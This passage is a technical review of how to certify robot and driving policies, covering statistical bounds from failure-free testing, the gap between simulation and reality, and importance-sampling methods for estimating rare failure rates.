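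Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers find and fix bugs, and to extrapolate. In one experimental program, each fix cut the failure rate by a factor of about four, so the program would reach the target after 23 fixes if the trend continued. But by then failures would be so rare that the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The other shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. This helps only with systems that receive inputs slowly, and even then testing takes too long. For a program that receives one input a minute, finding the last bug would take 42 years even if the tests ran a thousand times faster than real time.

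Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same limit by Bayesian reasoning, in which an assessor starts with some degree of belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose an assessor with no prior knowledge sees a system run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without one is then:

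$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

The system has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has, so an assessor who wants that chance of another billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. For a 95% chance of getting through some future period without failure, the system's failure-free record must be 19 times as long as that period.

Only strong prior beliefs can justify claiming much more reliability than failure-free testing shows, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify such beliefs for complex software. A developer's track record doesn't help much. If all ten of its previous projects met their target, an assessor who knows nothing else should still give the eleventh a one-in-twelve chance of missing it. Littlewood and Strigini did not think the requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour was absurd. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30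 years, it implies roughly a 10% chance of one such failure in a given critical system, and the overall risk is higher because each aircraft has many of these systems.

### Adding what the developer already knows

The probability that a machine is safe after passing a test at 95% confidence depends on how many of the designs tested were safe, so it need not be 95%. Suppose developers submit 100 designs for a picking arm. Ten of them fail once in 100,000 items, and the other ninety fail slightly more often than the acceptable limit of once in 10,000. If each arm handles 30,000 items, about seven of the good designs and four or five of the bad ones will finish without a failure. Nearly four in ten of the designs that pass are then unacceptable. If ninety designs were good and ten were bad, fewer than one in a hundred of those that pass would be unacceptable.

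The value of a failure-free record therefore depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand. Kalra and Paddock's calculation does not include this prior belief, although a developer who has analysed the design, run simulations and fitted a safety monitor has evidence besides the mileage.

The obvious remedy, a full Bayesian calculation, requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so detailed a belief. Convenient choices of distribution can be badly wrong. A uniform distribution, which may seem neutral, gives a car only about a one-in-90-million chance of being as safe as a human driver.

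*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) adapts conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets an engineering goal. Many probability distributions are consistent with that belief, and the calculation uses the one least favourable to the car.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the failure rate that the engineers aim for, $\theta$ the prior confidence that they have achieved it, and $p$ the higher rate that the developer wants to rule out. If the car drives $n$ miles without a death, the least favourable distribution puts the whole of $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$, because cars that are barely unacceptable are the hardest to expose. The confidence that the car is at least as good as $p$ is then no lower than:

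$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the engineers aim for a car 100 times as safe as a human driver and are 90% confident they have built one. The developer wants to claim only that the car is as safe as a human driver. Imagine 100 possible cars, of which 90 meet the goal and ten are slightly worse than human drivers. After 69 million miles, about 89 of the 90 good cars and about five of the ten bad ones would still have a clean record, so 95% of the cars with a clean record would be good. The developer therefore needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

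The saving depends almost entirely on $\theta$. Zhao and colleagues report the mileage for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the other rows follow from the same formula:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 1% | 699 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who gives the goal even odds needs almost exactly the mileage Kalra and Paddock calculated, and one who gives it lower odds needs more. An assessor who is already 95% sure that the car meets the goal needs no driving, because that assumes the conclusion. The method therefore moves the argument from mileage to the grounds for $\theta$, which need to be strong. In the example, the engineers are 90% sure, before any driving on public roads, that their car is 100 times as safe as a human driver.

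Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that avoid machine learning and can be verified by conventional means. An assessor could check how many similar subsystems, verified in the same way, later proved free of safety faults. This is plausible for a component that brings a car to a safe stop, but much less so for the whole car, because the component must first recognise that stopping is necessary. Strigini, a co-author of the 1993 and 2020 papers, still holds that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence could be justified beforehand.

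For the car in the example, one death during the test raises the formula's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical requirement rises only from 275 million to 435 million. After a death, the least favourable distribution is one in which every car that meets the goal has the lowest death rate that Zhao and colleagues consider possible, one in 10¹⁵ miles. Under that distribution, a single death is nearly conclusive evidence that this car does not meet the goal. The requirement after a death depends heavily on the assumed lowest rate, which hardly matters if there are no deaths. If the lowest rate were one death in 10¹² miles, the requirement after one death would be about 920 million miles.

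A certifier can also make a smaller claim. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that an aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more over its life but only about 1,000 before certification. The certifier initially needs confidence only in the first six months of flights by a few aircraft. If nothing goes wrong, that experience supports the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports that Bishop and colleagues have since developed a version of this staged approach for automated vehicles. The approach still relies on prior confidence, because by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 1,000 failure-free flights alone support 95% confidence in only about the next 50.

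### After a software change

Developers update their policies so often that they could never reach the required mileage if every update reset the count to zero. But carrying over the whole record would be reckless. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without trouble.

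Conservative Bayesian inference allows partial credit. The assessor states a confidence $\phi$ that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the calculation again uses the least favourable distribution consistent with this. Suppose the old version of the car in the example has driven its 69 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far the new version must drive before the developer can make the same claim for it:

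| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one adds 19 million miles to the required mileage. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice the mileage that the old one needed when it was first assessed. This is because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met the engineering goal, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse. If the developer could justify 90% confidence in the new version directly, assessing it afresh would require fewer miles.

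At 80% confidence, a longer failure-free record for the old version can even increase the mileage that the new one needs. This is because the better the old version appears, the easier it is for the new one to be worse, and the least favourable distribution puts increasing weight on this possibility.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that stays the same while its surroundings change, for example from winter to summer. They assume 80% prior confidence in a low failure rate for each season, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as winter driving accumulates, so summer testing is still needed. They base the 90% on a drop in the share of adverse conditions from 14% to 9%, which makes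 the belief reasonable but doesn't establish the exact figure of 90%. They leave software updates to future work.

Updates are the harder case for a learned policy because the effects of retraining are hard to contain. A fatal error might occur once in 100 million miles, and running the old and new versions on a fixed test suite can't support 99% confidence that such an error has not become more common. Until developers have better grounds for $\phi$, a cautious certifier should give the old version's record little weight after substantial retraining.

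### The assumptions

All these calculations assume independent trials and representative conditions, and the basic bound also assumes that the system does not change. Strigini accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful because it describes the best case, and evidence that is inadequate even in that case cannot support the claim.

Dependent trials can provide far less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the arm's 30,000 items arrive in batches of 100 identical packages, and the arm either handles a whole batch correctly or fails on all of it. The tester has run only 300 independent trials, so the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.01% to 1%. Cars that drive the same streets every day have a milder form of this problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for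 some dependence by treating the chance of a failure straight after another failure as a separate unknown.

Unrepresentative test conditions are worse, because more trials under the same conditions do not help. If one trip in 1,000 in service involves freezing rain and the test includes none, the car could crash on every trip in freezing rain and still have a perfect test record. Its failure rate in service could then be one in 1,000 trips, however many trips the test contained.

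The records also have to distinguish between kinds of failure. A car's safety monitor can brake for no reason or miss a real hazard, and a log may record only that it made a mistake, not which kind. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to interpret the missing details cautiously.

Finally, the bound applies to the system the testers ran. A finite test cannot establish how a system will behave if its behaviour changes after the test ends, whatever the cause.

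## Simulation experiments and how far they match the real world

Simulation can supply far more trials than testing on a road or in a warehouse. Ten thousand simulated cars, each averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock, would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in 46 days. But a confidence bound from those miles applies to the real car only if the real and simulated cars fail about equally often, and checking that requires real trials.

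### What a simulator has to reproduce

To test a policy in a closed loop, a simulator must generate sensor readings and compute the effects of the policy's actions. For the picking arm, it must produce a camera image of the bin, compute how a bottle slides or tips when the gripper touches it, and simulate whether a worker pulls a hand away. Errors in any of these can compound during a run.

**Physics engines** calculate motion and contact from equations and draw camera images from three-dimensional models. They also provide the exact positions and forces in the simulation, so a tester can check whether the gripper's force exceeded 50 newtons. They work best with rigid objects, and someone has to model each object and set its mass and friction.

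**Log replay** puts the policy into a recorded drive. The policy controls the simulated car, but the other vehicles usually keep to their recorded paths. The traffic is realistic until the car does something the original driver didn't. If it brakes early, the recorded car behind may drive into it. Developers can also use logs as a starting point for new tests. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes a program that searches for a simulated scene in which a drone behaves as it did in a real flight log, then alters the scene to make it more dangerous.

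**Hardware in the loop** connects the machine's real computer, and sometimes its real brakes or motors, to simulated surroundings. This can expose timing faults that appear only on the real computer. But the real parts can't run faster than real time, so this method offers less of a speed advantage.

**Digital twins** are virtual copies that keep exchanging data with a physical counterpart. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) contrasts them with offline simulators because a twin turns a near miss on the road into a new simulated scenario. The twin must align data that arrive at different rates, or the policy may face a scene that combines traffic lights from one moment with cars from another. Many researchers use the term more loosely, for any detailed virtual copy of a real place or robot.

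**Learned world models** are neural networks that predict future camera images from the current image and the robot's actions. The policy picks an action, the model generates the next frames, and the policy responds to those. Testers can create a new scene by editing a photograph, without building any objects. However, the generated video isn't guaranteed to obey physics. *ProWorld (2026)*, which presents one such model, shows vanishing objects and misplaced grasps in rival models' videos after about 20 seconds. The video also contains no force measurements, so it can't directly show whether the gripper stayed below 50 newtons.

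### The two parts of the simulation gap

The simulation gap is the difference between how the system fares in simulation and in the world. In the notation of He and colleagues, $\phi$ is the behaviour of the machine and $\pi$ the behaviour of its surroundings. Write $R(\phi, \pi)$ for the failure rate, and put a hat on anything simulated. The gap then splits in two:

$$R(\hat\phi,\hat\pi)-R(\phi,\pi)=\underbrace{R(\hat\phi,\hat\pi)-R(\phi,\hat\pi)}_{\text{error in the machine}}+\underbrace{R(\phi,\hat\pi)-R(\phi,\pi)}_{\text{error in the surroundings}}$$

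The term $R(\phi,\hat\pi)$ is the failure rate of the real machine in simulated surroundings, which hardware-in-the-loop testing approximates. Errors in modeling the machine and its surroundings can cancel. If the simulated gripper is too weak and the simulated boxes are too light, the simulated failure rate may match the real one, but the two will differ when the warehouse changes its boxes.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, measured both kinds of error. They built SIMPLER, which contains simulated copies of two common robot arm set-ups. To measure the error in how the simulated arm moves, they replayed commands recorded on the real arm and compared the gripper's path with the real one. They then searched for the joint stiffness and damping that made the paths most alike. Two other settings, with about two and three times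 the tracking error, made the simulator worse at ranking policies.

To measure how much error the simulated surroundings caused, the researchers replaced parts of the scene with images of the real one. On drawer opening and closing tasks, success rates in the plain simulation differed from the real ones by 27 percentage points on average. Using a photograph of the real background reduced this to 20 points, and also matching the colours and textures of the drawer and the arm reduced it to 14. Matching the background and the drawer but not the arm left a difference of 25 points, perhaps because the parts of the scene no longer looked consistent. They also varied masses and friction within plausible limits, which changed success rates by up to 15%.

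The split is less clear in practice than in the formula, because a camera image depends on both the machine and its surroundings. The Octo-Base policy, for example, never succeeded with the untuned simulated arm but succeeded in 29% of runs with one of the recoloured arms. People's reactions are even harder to check. A tester can replay the same commands to an arm but can't make a pedestrian behave the same way each time, so the best available comparison is between the general behaviour of simulated and real people.

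### The same crossing in simulation and on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues ran the same scenarios in simulation and on a test track in California. Their car was a Lincoln running Apollo, an open-source driving program. They built a simulated copy of the site from laser scans and photographs. In each scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian starts, how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating and how long the pedestrian stops. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

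About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers tested seven cases on the track, where a motorized platform pulled a dummy across the road. Three of the seven were marginal, meaning they were safe in simulation but similar to unsafe cases.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginal | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

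On the track, 62.5% of the runs that simulation had classed as unsafe proved unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93.3% of those it had classed as safe proved safe. Simulation worked well for finding dangerous tests, since a run from the unsafe group was about nine times as likely to be unsafe on the track as one from the other two groups.

The experiment involved only one driving system, so it provides no ranking of policies. It also leaves the failure rate almost unknown. Let $q$ be the share of scenarios that are unsafe in simulation, $c$ the share of those that are also unsafe in reality, and $m$ the share of simulated-safe scenarios that are unsafe in reality. The real failure rate is:

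$$p = cq + m(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.02$ and $c = 0.625$, the first term is 1.25%. The second depends almost entirely on $m$. If $m$ were 1 in 15, as in the track runs, the real failure rate would be 7.8%, nearly four times the simulated one. That is probably too high, because the researchers deliberately chose many marginal cases. But only five track runs tested clearly safe cases, and five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

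One run among the safe cases was unsafe. In simulation, the car had stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, further than in one of the clearly safe cases. On the track, it came within 1.94 metres in one run out of three. The simulated distance did not indicate this risk, which was apparent from the case's similarity to unsafe ones.

Track results also varied from run to run. In five runs of one marginal case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To allow for such differences, Fremont and colleagues used measurements from four track runs to simulate each run again five times. They compared the paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two timed paths, combining metres and seconds in one number. The distance was 5 to 11 between the track and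 the simulation, compared with 1 to 4 between repeats of the same simulation. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough on its own to support guarantees about the real car.

Even this small check took eight people a day, half of it spent setting up the equipment and the other half on about 25 runs.

### Ranking policies and estimating their failure rates

Developers of robot arms mostly use simulators to choose between policies, so they need simulators that rank policies correctly more than ones that predict exact success rates. Li, Hsu and colleagues explicitly aim for correct ranking rather than an exact reproduction of real performance, and they use two measures. Pearson's correlation, $r$, is 1 when simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. Mean maximum rank violation takes, for each policy, the largest difference in real success rate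 between it and any policy that simulation puts in the wrong order relative to it, then averages those differences over all policies. It is 0 when there are no misorderings.

A simulator can score perfectly on both correlation and rank violation and still be useless for a certificate, because its failure rates can be wrong. Suppose three policies succeed in 70%, 80% and 90% of real runs, but in 30%, 50% and 70% of simulated ones. The correlation is 1 and the rank violation is 0, yet the best policy fails in 30% of simulated runs and only 10% of real ones.

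SIMPLER ranks policies well, with an average correlation of 0.92 and a rank violation of 0.056 across six policies and three groups of tasks. The open-loop alternative, which measures errors on recorded actions, did worse, with a correlation of 0.31 and a rank violation of 0.375. In simulation, Octo-Base was more sensitive than another policy to the arm's appearance, and the researchers later confirmed this by covering the real arm in gift wrap. However, success rates in the best version of the drawer simulation were still 14 points off the real ones.

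Studies of world models since late 2025 show a similar pattern. The largest, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025), adapted a video generator to a two-armed robot. It compared eight versions of a policy on 80 scene-instruction combinations and validated the whole system with more than 1,600 real trials. *ProWorld* covers 12 policy-task pairs. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares three policies on three tasks. *DreamTrue* (2026) covers 24 combinations but uses a physics simulator instead of the real world.

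| Source | Agreement between policies | Agreement on success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Hsu and colleagues | Correlation 0.92 | 14 points apart on drawer tasks |
| Gemini Robotics Team | Correct order in familiar scenes | Simulated rates too low |
| ProWorld | Correlation 0.95 | Too high for weak policies |
| Persistent Robot World Models | Better than an earlier model | Simulated task progress too high |
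| DreamTrue | Rank correlation 0.94 | 7 points apart on average |

Simulation errors don't all go in one direction, so a certifier can't apply a standard correction. A certifier may be able to use paired real trials to correct the bias measured for one simulator, robot and set of tasks, but that measurement is little help in predicting the bias for a different combination.

*ProWorld* gives enough detail to show how large the problem is. The line that best fits its results is:

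$$\text{simulated success} = 0.82 \times \text{real success} + 10.5 \text{ points}$$

A policy that always fails in reality would appear to succeed in about 10% of runs. If the line holds for policies that never fail, they would appear to fail in about 7% of runs, which is roughly 700 times the threshold of 10⁻⁴ for manipulation robots. An error of this size matters little when comparing two policies if one succeeds twice as often as the other, but it makes the model useless for telling whether a good policy meets the threshold.

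One cause of overestimation is that world models generate false successes. *DreamTrue* describes earlier models in which the robot misses an object but the generated video still shows the task completed. Its training method reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. Training on failures also lowered the constant in *ProWorld*'s fitted line from 18.4 to 10.5 points.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations (2026)* reports the highest correlation, 0.983, for six policies, each tested on the same 90 sessions. But the world model received the full sequence of actions from each real run, so the policies never had to respond to the model's mistakes. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents (2026)*, policies choose their actions from the generated frames, so the same policy may act differently in different world models. This test is harder and closer to how the robot will operate.

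Some of these comparisons also use little real data. *Persistent Robot World Models* uses five real runs for each policy on each task. *Physical Canvas (2026)*, which adds touch to vision, uses three batches of 20 scenes. In that paper, extra training on the state of the scene raised the correlation with real success from 0.60 to 0.89, averaged across four tasks, but made almost no difference on one of them.

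*WorldFailBench (2026)* tests whether world models reproduce the type of failure and the stage at which it happens, as well as success rates. It compared six models on two tasks with a real robot, sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes. Which model was most accurate depended on the task and on which of these properties was measured. *GigaWorld-1 (2026)* lists ranking, success prediction and risk profile as separate things that a world model should preserve, but its main measure is still the correlation between real and simulated success. That measure is sensible for developers, but it leaves the certifier's question mostly unexamined.

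### Injecting faults with EAST

Testers can also create problems on purpose. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, describe a system that does this in three stages. They call its test environment a digital twin, although it is a physics simulation with no physical robot attached.

EAST first generates the tests. Its eight kinds of fault are based on 15 papers about unsafe robot behaviour and include hiding an object from the camera, swapping two objects in the instruction, reducing friction, delaying one arm and letting go too early when passing something between hands. EAST discards faults that make no sense for a given task and fixes the list of tests before running any of them. It then runs each test and checks that the fault occurred. Finally, it checks whether the policy encountered the intended danger, whether it broke a safety rule and, separately, whether it completed the task.

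Tian and colleagues compared EAST with two simpler methods, one that picked valid faults at random and one that always used the first applicable rule. They used six two-armed manipulation tasks and two policies, which gave 74 possible combinations of task, policy and fault. Each method had a budget of 600 tests. The coverage figures below are for each of five rounds of testing.

| Method | Valid tests | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs that completed the task | Combinations covered | Distinct unsafe behaviours |
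|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 515 | 182 | 82 | 63 | 27 |
| Random | 546 | 197 | 93 | 53–59 | 39 |
| Rule-based | 600 | 248 | 106 | 12 | 8 |

EAST covered the most combinations, which helps a certifier who wants to know that every listed fault was tested. But with the same budget, random selection found slightly more unsafe runs than EAST and many more distinct kinds of unsafe behaviour. The rule-based method produced the most unsafe runs by repeating a few productive tests, which is another reason not to judge a test method by the number of failures it finds.

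Across the three methods, 281 of the 627 unsafe runs, or 45%, still completed the task. A tester who looked only at task success would have missed them all. Some of these violations were mild. One run counted as unsafe because the robot first released a container more than a few centimetres from the right place, though it later corrected this. A certifier would need to separate such cases from those that could injure someone.

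The researchers also ran the tasks with no fault and with ordinary random variation in the scene, and recorded no unsafe runs. These results don't show how often the robots act unsafely in normal use, because under EAST's rules a run counts as a safety failure only if the policy encountered one of the intended dangers, and none of these runs contained one.

In EAST, 35% of valid tests ended unsafely, but this is also not the failure rate a certificate needs, because the tests introduced faults deliberately. To estimate that rate, a certifier must know how often each fault occurs in service. In a separate check, delaying one arm led to a safety violation in 34% of runs. If such delays affected one pick in 10,000, they would add 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure rate per item, a third of the manipulation threshold. EAST doesn't give the actual frequency of these delays, and Tian and colleagues leave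 tests on physical robots to future work.

### How far a certifier can rely on simulation

Simulation is already good enough for most of what developers do, such as ranking policies, catching faults introduced by an update and finding scenarios worth trying on a real machine. MazraehKhatiri reports that ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, tried his simulated tests for six months. The tests exposed faults in its algorithms that manual testing had missed, and the company made the tests a required check before each release. The Gemini Robotics Team used edited images to look for unsafe behaviour around hazards, then reproduced examples on the real robot. In this kind of work, a false alarm wastes only one real trial, and the simulated failure rate doesn't need to be accurate.

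Simulated tests can also be repeated more exactly than track tests. When Tian and colleagues replayed 1,600 tests exactly, every replay had the same safety-relevant outcome as the original. An engineer can therefore change one thing and see its effect, which is difficult on a track, where a vehicle repeating the same test can miss a pedestrian by three metres or by fourteen.

Simulation may understate risk because it leaves out some hazards. A physics engine contains only the hazards that someone built into it. EAST's faults come from published problems, so any kind of fault that nobody has described will be missing. World models learn from recordings, which contain few accidents. Developers can increase the risk of misleading results by training a system in the same simulator they later use to test it. Li, Hsu and colleagues note that earlier research found that navigation policies trained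 this way may exploit a simulator's flaws.

A pessimistic simulator doesn't solve this, because it may predict too many dropped objects and still miss the one situation in which the arm closes on a hand. In the formula $p = cq + m(1-q)$, the falsely predicted drops affect $c$, while the missed situation adds to $m$.

When the threshold is low, whether a system meets it depends mainly on $m$. If a picking arm never fails in simulation, however many runs its developers try, its real failure rate is $m$. To show that $m$ is below 10⁻⁴, the developers would need 30,000 failure-free real picks, as many as they would need without a simulator.

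Testers of a picking robot can reduce the number of real picks only if they know something about where simulation and reality disagree. If they could show that disagreements occur only with transparent packaging, for example, they could concentrate the real picks there. The track experiment hints at such a pattern, since the only danger missed in simulation was close to scenarios already unsafe in simulation, but one run is far too little to establish it.

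## Sampling methods that aim tests at rare failures

Even with a simulator that matched the real world exactly, testers would need an enormous number of runs to measure how often a rare failure occurs, because nearly every run would end safely. They can avoid most of those runs by steering the simulation towards danger. But the results can support a certificate only if they can work out how often the same failures would occur without the steering.

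### Finding failures and measuring their frequency

Falsification is the search for any scenario in which a system breaks a safety requirement. A search program runs a scenario, records how close the system came to a violation, changes the scenario to bring the system closer, and repeats. Adaptive stress testing does this search with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. An adversary program controls disturbances such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. Its reward goes up when the system fails and down when the disturbances are improbable, so the search favours more likely failures.

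If a search finds 50 crashes in 1,000 runs, the 5% depends on the search program as much as on the car, so it does not reveal the car's crash rate. A better program would find more crashes with the same car. A search that finds no crashes is also hard to interpret, because the program may not have tested the situations in which the car crashes.

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, distinguish falsification, which shows that a system can fail, from estimation, which measures the probability of failure. They consider it trivial to show that a car in city traffic can fail, and more important to learn how often and in which ways it does. One avoidable crash may justify rejecting a car, but a certifier needs an estimate to compare a system with a risk threshold.

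### Importance sampling

Plain sampling draws scenarios at their natural frequency, from the distribution $P$. If the failure rate is $p$ and the tester makes $n$ runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a share of $p$, is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

The product $np$ is the expected number of failures, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, that takes 100 million runs.

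Suppose again that a worker's hand is in the picking arm's bin in one of every 100,000 picks, but the arm now closes on only one in ten of those hands. Its failure rate is then 10⁻⁶ per pick. In plain sampling, 99,999 of every 100,000 simulated picks have no hand in the bin, so they provide no data on how often the arm closes on a hand that is there.

With importance sampling, the tester draws scenarios from a different distribution $q$, called the proposal, in which danger is more common. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ shows how to correct for this:

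$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[w(x)\,f(x)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

As before, $f(x)$ is 1 for an unsafe outcome and 0 otherwise. The weight $w(x)$ corrects for the oversampling, so a scenario that the tester draws 1,000 times as often as it would naturally occur gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is the average of the weighted results. As long as $q$ gives some probability to every scenario in which the system can fail, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions of the test.

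For the arm, the tester can put a simulated hand in the bin on every pick without changing anything else. Every scenario then has a weight of 10⁻⁵, and the arm fails in a tenth of the runs. The relative error is $\sqrt{0.9/(0.1n)} = 3/\sqrt{n}$, which falls to 10% after 900 runs. Plain sampling needs about 110,000 times as many runs.

The tester can use fewer runs by assuming that the dangerous picks are those with a hand in the bin, and that these make up one in 100,000 picks. If hands are actually in the bin twice as often, the estimate will be half the true rate, no matter how many runs the tester makes.

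In theory, the best proposal draws only failures, in proportion to their natural frequency. Every weight then equals $p$, and a single run gives the exact answer. But constructing that proposal requires knowing $p$, so practical methods can only approximate it.

### When the proposal misses a failure

Suppose the arm has a second fault that occurs only when there is no hand in the bin. In four of every million picks, the arm loses its grip on a heavy item at speed and the item hits someone nearby. The arm's true failure rate is now 5 × 10⁻⁶, but a tester who puts a hand in every bin never sees the second fault. The tester's estimate is still 10⁻⁶, give or take 10% after 900 runs and 1% after 90,000.

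More testing makes this error harder to notice. The tester calculates the error bar from the spread of observed results, so a type of failure that never appears in the tests doesn't widen it.

The usual precaution is a defensive mixture, in which the tester draws a share $\alpha$ of the runs from the targeted distribution $s$ and the rest from natural conditions:

$$q(x) = \alpha\,s(x) + (1-\alpha)\,P(x)$$

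Every natural scenario can now occur in the test, and no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. If half the runs are natural, the largest possible weight is 2.

This does not fix the estimate in a small test. Among 1,800 runs, about 900 are natural, and the chance that any of those includes a flying item is about 0.4%, so the tester will almost always miss the fault and report 10⁻⁶ as before. In the rare test that includes a flying item, one failure with a weight of 2 pushes the estimate above 10⁻³, more than 200 times the true rate. The estimate is right on average only because these rare overestimates balance the many underestimates.

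The mixture does provide an upper bound on the rate of faults the tester did not foresee, such as the flying item. The natural runs are ordinary trials, so if a fault appears in none of the 900, its rate is below about 3/900. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁶ would take three million natural runs. The 110,000-fold saving therefore applies only to failures the tester knew to look for.

### Long scenarios and the curse of rarity

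Hands in a bin are easy to target because one variable accounts for the danger. On a road, dozens of drivers make several decisions a second, and a crash may need an unlucky sequence of them. The weight of a simulated drive is the product of the weights of all its altered decisions, so weights can vary enormously and a few drives can dominate the estimate. For example, if altering each decision raises the average squared weight by 10%, then 300 independent decisions raise it by a factor of $1.1^{300}$, or more than a trillion.

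Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, use the term "curse of rarity" for the combination of rare dangerous events and a large number of variables. This problem affects learning as well as measurement. For example, a neural network trained to create dangerous traffic for tests has to learn from crashes, which hardly ever occur in the training data.

Liu and Feng's main theorem compares estimating the signal that guides a network's training from all the data with estimating it from only the critical moments. If the uncritical data contribute nothing on average, both estimates are right on average. Suppose also that the typical size of a sample's contribution does not depend on whether the moment is critical, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible early in training. Then, if critical moments make up one in $10^r$ samples, the estimate from all the data has at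 least $10^r$ times the variance of the other. They describe this growth as exponential in the rarity $r$, which means that events ten times as rare give at least ten times the variance.

One remedy is to alter very few decisions. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) added only occasional hostile manoeuvres to the simulated traffic. Another is to let the proposal distribution depend on the situation at each moment. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tried this on four systems that make sequences of decisions in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, and report more accurate estimates of failure probability than with plain sampling or earlier importance sampling methods.

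### Dense reinforcement learning

The largest speed-ups reported for driving come from Feng, Sun and colleagues in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the cars around the tested vehicle to choose when to make a hostile manoeuvre and which one. At all other times, those cars drove as people do in recorded traffic.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of the task, in which the only goal was to cause as many crashes as possible. Dense reinforcement learning deletes every moment when a crash is not realistically possible within the next second or so, then joins the remaining moments as if they were consecutive. In that experiment, this removed 80.5% of drives completely and 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on the full data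 made no progress.

A network that causes many crashes is useful for falsification, but estimating the crash rate requires a different reward. Feng and colleagues derived one from the variance of the estimate. Each crash incurs a penalty that grows with its weight, so training discourages test traffic that makes naturally common crashes too rare.

They also found that the way the training data are collected matters. In one variant, the network learned from traffic it controlled. Crashes became much more frequent during training, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. The version that worked learned from traffic controlled by a separate, fixed rule. A certifier therefore shouldn't take a high number of crashes as a sign that a test environment measures risk well.

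The basic experiment simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives with plain sampling and an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. At a roundabout, the number of tests needed fell from 8.9 million to 3,760, a similar reduction. Feng and colleagues claim speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. These figures leave out the simulation needed for training, although the same trained traffic worked for a second driving model without adjustment.

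Uneven weights offset much of the benefit of making crashes more frequent. The tested car crashed in 0.32% of drives in the trained traffic and in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of drives in natural traffic, so crashes became about 20,000 times as frequent, but the number of drives needed fell only by a factor of about 2,000. With equal weights, the test would have needed about 30 crashes to reach its precision, but its 91,000 drives contained about 290.

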